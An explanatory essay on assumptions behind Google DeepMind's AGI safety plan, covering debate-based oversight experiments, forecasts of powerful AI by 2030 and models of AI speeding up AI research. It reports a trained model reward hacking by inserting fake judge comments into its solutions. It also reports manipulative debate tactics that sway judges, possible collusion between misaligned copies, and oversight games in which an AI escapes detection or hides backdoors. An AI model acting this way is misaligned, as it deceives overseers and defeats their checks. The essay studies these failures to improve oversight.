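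The main results also assume that a checkable argument exists for whichever answer is correct. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may have good reasons that nobody can put into words, such as a pattern learned from a vast amount of data. The theorems also assume that the debaters have settled into their best strategies, and training may not produce such debaters. Finally, the human judge has to be reliable on the small questions at the end, a condition that *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes explicit. A developer can manage random mistakes by asking several people, but mistakes that most people make in the same direction are harder to handle, and the procedure has to be safe despite them.

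### Tests with a weaker overseer

Nobody can yet test human oversight of AI that is superhuman in every area, so researchers create a smaller gap in ability between the judge and the AI. They hide information from the judge, use a weaker model as the judge, or ask people about subjects they don't know. Shah and colleagues warn that each method has drawbacks. For example, a person who cannot see a document can still reason well about it, while a weak model may reason too poorly to follow the debate.

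Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape detection or mislead and the other tries to prevent it. For debate, one of the games, they used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four datasets. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines relating this rating to skill at each role, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. The estimates allow for intermediate models, each overseeing the next, where these would help.

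| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has the best result in the table, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate therefore implies that the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate. It is also an extrapolation, because the ratings of the models tested ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. More encouragingly, the fitted lines show that better models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge in debate.

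Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps, testing five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model proposed an answer, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the full problem and answer. They compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

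Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they had previously accepted. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis. The second condition is worrying for human oversight, because checking takes effort and people who trust an assistant may stop doing it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from one independent critique.

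Debate can help human judges too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most of the public. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference.

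A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time is still a poor source of rewards, though developers could get better rewards by using only confident verdicts. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 75 percent confident, 74 percent were right. Using weaker models as judges instead of people did not solve the problem. Of eight models tested without planted beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of one, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent. It reduced the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent and had no significant effect on the other six.

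Weak judges may need a less combative format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse with stronger judges.

### Debate as a training method

None of the models in these experiments had been trained to win the debates. The safety plan needs debate to work during training, when a model has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Several of them, including Rohin Shah, also worked on the 2025 paper.

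Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the judge accepted a wrong solution. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to how often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution less often.

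Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent when the model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

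The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without this limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a length limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining subtle errors, which the most capable systems are likely to make.

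The gap between the judge and the model was also small. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own, and the model started slightly below that. This is a realistic test of one generation of AI supervising the next, but a much less direct test of whether people can supervise AI far more capable than they are.

### If the judge is biased or untrustworthy

Sceptics can accept all this and still object that debate is no more reliable than its judge. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to prefer longer answers and answers that match their own opinions, among other weaknesses. A model trained on human verdicts could learn to exploit these weaknesses.

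In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily manipulative arguments sway people who judge debates. They produced 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of them, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulation helped both correct and incorrect sides, and moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

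The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick might have less effect. But training also selects for whatever works, and could produce more effective tricks than these. Both debaters would learn them, whereas only one side used them in the experiment. The truth might keep its advantage if the tricks cancelled out, but not if they obscured the evidence.

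Shah and colleagues reply that bias affects every method of oversight, and that developers can respond if it turns out to be a problem in practice. They could avoid questions on which people are badly biased, or model human bias and correct the verdicts for it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the problem is real, so it matters whether the correction works. Developers can measure bias only on questions with known answers, so they would have to assume that people err in the same way on the harder questions where the correction matters.

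Groups of judges are another possible remedy. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Voting helps less with errors that everyone shares, a danger seen in panels of AI judges. When the judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones if the panel consisted of copies of the same model, but less often if it mixed different models.

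It is also unclear whether AI judges can be trusted. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared training may make the same mistakes, and that training concentrates their errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice. Two copies of a misaligned model might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their tests. Debate discourages this by rewarding one copy at the other's expense, but that works only if the copies care more about winning than about a goal they share.

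Shah and colleagues propose keeping people involved in training, testing and monitoring, and handing over parts of the judging only as an AI system earns their trust. They do not say how much trust is enough. In a later work, *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, including Shah, aim for teams in which people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses. Such teams can fail if people come to accept whatever the AI system recommends, a risk Shah and colleagues recognise.

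### Moderately stronger systems

Shah and colleagues think amplified oversight can handle an AI system with "moderately stronger capabilities or concepts" than its overseer, but they do not expect it to work at every level of ability. It may fail with superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for general intelligence far beyond anything human. They leave the particular risks of superintelligence to future research because nobody yet knows what abilities such a system would have. They do not define "moderately", and no experiment so far shows where the limit lies.

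If the assumption is right, capability will grow beyond the range where this oversight works. The plan then relies on bootstrapping through a series of systems, each only moderately stronger than the last, and every step has to succeed. For example, if there are five independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 77 percent.

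## The assumption that powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030

This is the most modest of the five assumptions. Shah and colleagues ask only that a developer take a wide range of dates seriously, including early ones. By "short timelines" they mean Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade, but they don't give a probability for that or a most likely year.

Someone who expects Exceptional AGI in 2040 can therefore accept the assumption, unless they are almost certain that it will not come by 2030.

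### The forecasts the paper relied on

Many early forecasters tried to predict when computers would match the brain. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good used an estimate of about 10¹² neurons in the brain, assumed computer parts would keep shrinking, and arrived at 1993, give or take ten years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the human retina with computer-vision programs and concluded in 1998 that affordable hardware would match the brain in the 2020s.

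Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. Cotra used estimates of the brain's computation, for example over a lifetime of learning, to work out how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra then projected improvements in algorithms, the falling cost of computation and the most that anyone would spend on one training run to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast added a growth model in which research spending rises, but it reused Cotra's training requirements, so the two forecasts are not independent.

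Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Forecast | What it dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Researcher survey, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
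| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2043 |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |

None of these milestones is Exceptional AGI. The surveys' milestone is much harder to reach because it includes physical work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people. An AI system could outperform 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of desk work years before machines could take over all plumbing work. The surveyed researchers would probably have given earlier dates for Exceptional AGI. It is less clear whether transformative AI would come before or after Exceptional AGI, because transformative AI is defined by how much the world changes.

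The medians also matter less here than the chance of an early arrival. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Davidson had been more sceptical in 2021, giving AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036. He based that estimate on the record of comparable undertakings, without considering how AI works.

Shah and colleagues cite Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, as their best example of support for short timelines. In October 2024 its users gave an 80 percent chance that an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, up from 26 percent in May 2020. In this test, three judges each interview the AI system and three people, for two hours apiece, and the system passes if at least two judges think it is a person. The forecast is weak evidence about Exceptional AGI, because a system could keep up a convincing conversation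 for two hours without the skills of a top engineer or lawyer.

Shah and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that forecasters have a poor record. Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions from before 2015 and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Forecasters often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The three most recent medians in the table also fall in that range, at 18, 20 and 24 years ahead. These medians may still be right, but the exact years deserve little weight.

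### Eighteen months of predictions, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the steps towards AGI for the 18 months to October 2026, since forecasts of AGI itself can't be scored yet. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

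Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI systems had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

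The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

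Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread low test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a model that seems stuck near the bottom may be only a few doublings from the top.

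The first of these reasons may make the general record look somewhat worse than it is. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, their misses on mathematics, programming and revenue amount to one mistake rather than three. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. They erred mainly on things that are easy to measure, whereas Exceptional AGI also has to do work that is hard to grade. Still, almost all the errors were underestimates, which makes it harder to dismiss an arrival by 2030.

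### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast for AGI twice in 2026. In April he thought it would very likely arrive within five years, and in June he said three to five. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes these forecasts and gives his definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports a looser definition, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Neither definition requires the 99th-percentile performance that defines Exceptional AGI, so Exceptional AGI could come later.

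In December 2025, Shane Legg repeated his prediction of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, which he says he first made in 2009.

Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound imminent. Todd found that events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If longer forecasts slipped in the same proportion, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

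The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has no AI company to promote and was until recently a prominent sceptic of short timelines. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. That is a higher bar than Exceptional AGI. Patel was impressed by how quickly AI went from failing at high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects similarly fast progress in AI research, where companies mainly need to find out what works.

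Some forecasts are shorter still. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate as a safety method, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. This is Patel's summary of his view, as given in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### The case for a longer wait

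Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In a conversation hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil argued that the evidence is too weak to expect AI research to keep speeding itself up for long without more computation. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of that happening within three years. Very short forecasts depend heavily on this feedback loop. Without it, progress depends more on chips, data and experiments, which take time to build up.

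Erdil and Hassabis disagree partly because they use different definitions. Full automation requires AI to do all work, so Erdil could expect Exceptional AGI well before 2040.

A more practical argument comes from people's experience of working with AI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the gains that the essay describes. Patel, who wrote the essay, partly agrees. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He also thinks it naive to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. This matters for the 2025 assumption because Exceptional AGI must be able to learn new skills. A model that solves famous problems but cannot learn a job over several months, as a new employee would, might not qualify.

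Forecasts that rely on accelerating progress are also fragile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly shift its endpoint, and that companies or governments might deliberately slow development. Mowshowitz takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously but thinks some people who now expect it have overreacted to recent evidence.

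These are good reasons to doubt that Exceptional AGI will arrive by 2030, but they do not come close to ruling it out. Even Erdil, who is on the cautious side of the debate, puts the chance of a runaway loop within three years at 10 to 20 percent. A developer could hardly ignore that chance when the possible harm is severe. The assumption is safer in late 2026 than when Shah and colleagues made it.

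### How the anytime rule selects research

Shah and colleagues want a safety approach that can be used at short notice, in case powerful AI comes soon. They compare it to an "anytime" algorithm in computer science, which gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped. In practice, this limits the research to work that fits the way companies already train and run their models.

Amplified oversight can fit into existing training because it improves feedback that the process already uses. Robust training adds difficult cases to the examples that a model already learns from. Monitors, permissions and sandboxes operate outside the trained model, so a developer can tighten them without retraining it.

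The rule leaves out research that may take many years to produce anything usable, even if it might eventually make AI much safer. Shah and colleagues name three examples:

- **Agent foundations** is the largely mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs and to act on them. A good theory might show which designs would stay safe as they became more capable, but no developer can train a model with it yet.
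- **The science of deep learning** seeks to explain why neural networks learn what they learn. With a mature version, developers might predict how a model will behave in new situations instead of testing it and hoping that the tests were broad enough.
- **Formal methods** use mathematical proof to guarantee that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers already do this for some software, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does not seriously harm people", or how to prove that a large language model meets it.

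The rule allows methods that are not yet ready for use. The plan includes interpretability, which Shah and colleagues say still needs basic science, and debate, which has unsolved problems of its own. Both qualify because researchers can try them on existing models, but a method that is compatible with those models may still be unready when a developer needs it.

The approach also works best if powerful AI arrives early. A system built in 2028 will probably resemble the models of 2026, so measures designed for those models should mostly work for it too. By 2045, developers may be building AI in a very different way, and today's measures may no longer fit. A later arrival would also leave more time for foundational research.

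### The cost of being wrong

If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and safety researchers have worked only on long-term theory, the developer would have no tested monitors and no reliable way to judge answers that its staff cannot check. A half-finished theory would offer little protection, so the developer would have to either hold the system back, perhaps while competitors release theirs, or use it without adequate safeguards. If severe harm results, there may be no chance to try again.

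If powerful AI arrives in 2045 and everyone has worked only on safety measures for current models, those measures will still have been useful for the weaker systems built in the meantime. Researchers will have had nearly two decades to notice that something was missing. But they cannot always make up for a late start by spending more. A line of research that needs fifteen years has to begin by 2030 to be ready in 2045, and it needs people who have spent part of their careers on it. If the current measures stop working on systems far more capable than their overseers, the harm in 2045 could be just as severe as in 2028.

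A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the chance that powerful AI arrives early, and suppose that a developer can afford only one kind of research. Measures for current models are the better choice if

p × (loss from lacking them) > (1 − p) × (loss from lacking foundations)

If p is 15 percent, the loss on the left has to be more than about 5.7 times (0.85 ÷ 0.15) as large as the loss on the right. If p is 50 percent, it only has to be larger. The chance to correct course before 2045 is a good reason to think that the loss on the right, from lacking foundations, is smaller, but it is far from obvious that it is smaller by a factor of 5.7. The case for the anytime rule therefore became stronger in 2026, as many forecasters raised their estimates of p.

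A real developer can fund both kinds of research, and Mowshowitz argues that a plan needs both. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than the shortest forecasts allow, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later. He has seen no plan that would be likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027, so measures that are quick to apply may still be far from enough.

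### If every developer makes the same choice

Shah and colleagues partly concede this. They consider the anytime rule right for a leading AI developer's main safety approach, but write that longer-term research is "also worth investing in". They do not say who should do it or how much Google DeepMind will contribute.

When the paper appeared, Mowshowitz objected that giving up on long-term work would be a major mistake if developers did it collectively. One company can reasonably leave a subject to others, but every company has the same reason to do so. Their plans were already fairly similar in 2025. Shah and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 approach as the closest to their own, and OpenAI's 2022 plan was to automate alignment research. Universities would be the natural place for slow and risky research, but Mowshowitz doubted that they had the speed, resources or willingness to do it.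 Charities fund some of this work but have limited capacity, while Google could easily afford it.

A developer can accept the objection and still follow the anytime rule. When hundreds of people already work on monitoring and almost nobody works on agent foundations, one more researcher may well contribute more to agent foundations, even if that work is less likely to matter. A fixed share of each company's safety budget would be enough to keep the longer-term work going.

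Developers might reply that AI will soon be able to do the foundational research itself. The mathematical results of 2026 make this more believable than it was a year earlier, especially for formal methods, where software can check the proofs. It is less convincing for agent foundations, where much of the difficulty is finding the right questions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. People would also have to trust the answers, and they would have good reason to doubt a theory of alignment written by a misaligned system.

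## The assumption that AI may speed up AI research

AI systems that do research could help build better AI systems, which would then do better research. Shah and colleagues think this feedback loop could plausibly make progress faster and faster, and although they do not predict that it will, they want developers to plan for it.

Although few people dispute that AI can help with research, it is unclear whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. A better AI system does more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so further improvements take more work. The 2025 paper calls the outcome a "foom" if the extra research more than makes up for the harder problems and progress accelerates, and a "fizzle" if it falls short and progress slows down. Both terms come from Erdil and colleagues (2024).

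### A model of research that feeds itself

Shah and colleagues describe the loop with a growth model from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work, and let I be the inputs to research. The model is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra input helps. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. At lower values, some of the extra input is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate from the same input halves each time A doubles.

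Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power, c:

1. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so I = c × A.
2. Putting this into the model gives a growth rate of θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).
3. The growth rate is the speed of improvement, dA/dt, divided by A. Multiplying by A gives dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If λ is smaller than β, the software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. The ratio r = λ ÷ β, known as the returns to research, is therefore above 1 in a foom and below 1 in a fizzle.

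With β set to 1, λ equals r, and each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12% longer | 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the total is 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, or about 7.7 years, when software efficiency in the model becomes infinite. No real system can reach that point. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to slow progress well before then, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

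The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so also depends on β. If r were still 1.2 but β were 0.5, each doubling would take only 7 percent less time than the last.

### What the estimates of r show

There is little good data on the returns to research on the most advanced AI, so Erdil and colleagues estimated r for other kinds of software. Their best data came from computer chess, where they found r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A value of 1 is only 1.1 standard errors higher, so the chess data fit either outcome. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant.

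This evidence is enough to support the assumption that a speed-up is plausible, but not a forecast, because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and small differences around it lead to very different outcomes.

Shah and colleagues also draw on economists, who disagree widely. Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that an economic take-off driven by computing was probably a century or more away. Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9 percent to US output over ten years. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds that AI would make economic growth about ten times faster by the end of the century. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to nearly all of it is three years.

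Much of this disagreement is about whether machines can fully replace human labour across the economy. That question matters less for the safety plan than it may seem, because a company could automate its own software research long before AI transformed farming or construction, and this might barely change national output figures.

### Experiments that take computing power

The growth model holds computing power fixed, which makes it too pessimistic because companies keep buying more chips. It also assumes that research requires only thinking, when researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so in this respect it is too optimistic.

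A small extension, which is not in the paper, shows how much experiments could matter. Suppose that research depends equally on thinking, which grows with A, and on computing power for experiments, K, which stays fixed:

I = √(c × A × K)

Doubling A now increases I by only about 41 percent. By the same steps as above, growth accelerates only if λ ÷ 2 is larger than β, so r has to be above 2 instead of 1. The chess estimate of 0.83 is far below 2.

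This version is probably too pessimistic, since better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Genewein and colleagues add that more capable researchers may need fewer experiments because they start with better hypotheses. But the extension could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If every new idea needs a large training run, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu studied in 2025 whether limited computing power would stop an intelligence explosion in this way.

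### Other brakes on the loop

The 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues covers more ways for AI to improve itself than the growth model does. AI systems can write better code and design better chips. They can also produce data, such as proofs and worked solutions, that later systems learn from. Groups of AI systems might gain from specialising, as people do, and use the resources they save to expand. If progress through one of these routes slowed, improvement could therefore continue through another.

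The report also examines the objection that research gets harder as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from higher spending. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone give a factor of 4.5 a year, and at that rate it would take almost two years, which is still much faster than training people.

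The evaluation problem, as Genewein and colleagues call it, may be a more serious obstacle. A system that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change was an improvement. In chess it can count wins, but nobody has a score for general intelligence that works beyond the human level and that AI systems could calculate quickly enough. Without one, self-improvement might stall or produce systems that are good only at passing their own tests. Chip manufacturing, physical experiments and a deliberate political slowdown could also limit self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know how much any of these would matter.

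Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more broadly sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI may have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet, and slow enough for societies to adapt. This is more persuasive about hospitals and government offices than about AI companies, where the people who build a new tool are also its first users, so the usual delay between invention and adoption can be very short.

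### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months, which means eightfold growth a year instead of a little over threefold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

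Time horizon estimates are imprecise because few of the earlier tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model with a 12-hour time horizon also may not be able to replace a researcher for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. The fair comparison is with a freelancer or a new employee, not someone who already knows the project.

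Time horizons measure what AI can do, but they don't show how much faster research has become. The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

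There are reasons for caution. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Its estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where AI has advanced fastest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning about bottlenecks, the question that matters most for r.

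### From a speed-up to an explosion

A doubled pace does not mean that r is above 1. If AI gives a company the equivalent of many extra researchers, progress gets faster even in a fizzle, but the boost fades as problems become harder. Showing that r is above 1 would require the pace to keep rising without additional chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the evidence by dividing the loop into three stages:

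- **Better models supply more research labour.** This stage turned out much stronger than Davidson had expected, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in useful work.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** The growth of computing power had not sped up, yet progress had. This rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour is useless without extra chips. It does not show that labour could go on making up for chips indefinitely.
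- **More research effort produces better models.** Davidson raised this estimate only slightly. Some recent gains came easily because reinforcement learning had opened up a new source of progress, and that may not happen again.

The half-and-half model above helps explain the middle stage. With λ = 1, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much thinking, and quadrupling it takes sixteen times as much. One would therefore expect a twofold speed-up early on, even if experiments eventually became the main constraint. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case more thinking could not replace the chips they need.

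Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that it "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that pace. The difference between the two outcomes may matter less to a safety team than to an economist, since either would leave much less time.

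### Google DeepMind's own use of AI in research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to guide a search through computer programs. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster methods of multiplying matrices and with improvements to circuits in production chips. Both feed directly back into AI, because most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve works where a computer can score each candidate program, so it is evidence of AI self-improvement on well-defined problems but provides little evidence about whether AI can choose which problems to work on.

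Everyday research is much messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. Google's figures appear in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the time horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores was 41 times as long as the one Google found in real work and 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found.

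Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read benchmark results as forecasts of automation. But it does not contradict METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because a researcher who hands AI dozens of half-hour jobs every day can get much more done even if no AI system could run the whole project. Still, short time horizons in real work suggest that full automation, which the growth model assumes, is further away than the benchmarks imply.

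### Why safety research has to speed up too

At ten times the old pace, a year of AI progress would take about five weeks. A developer might discover a new problem in one model and have only days to solve it before training the next. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave very little calendar time to react, but they do not count it as a jump in capability, because the research effort would have grown as well.

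In response, Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research. AI systems would first assist human researchers, as many already do. Developers would then delegate increasingly complex research and engineering to these systems. Eventually, Shah and colleagues write, keeping pace will require AI to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety".

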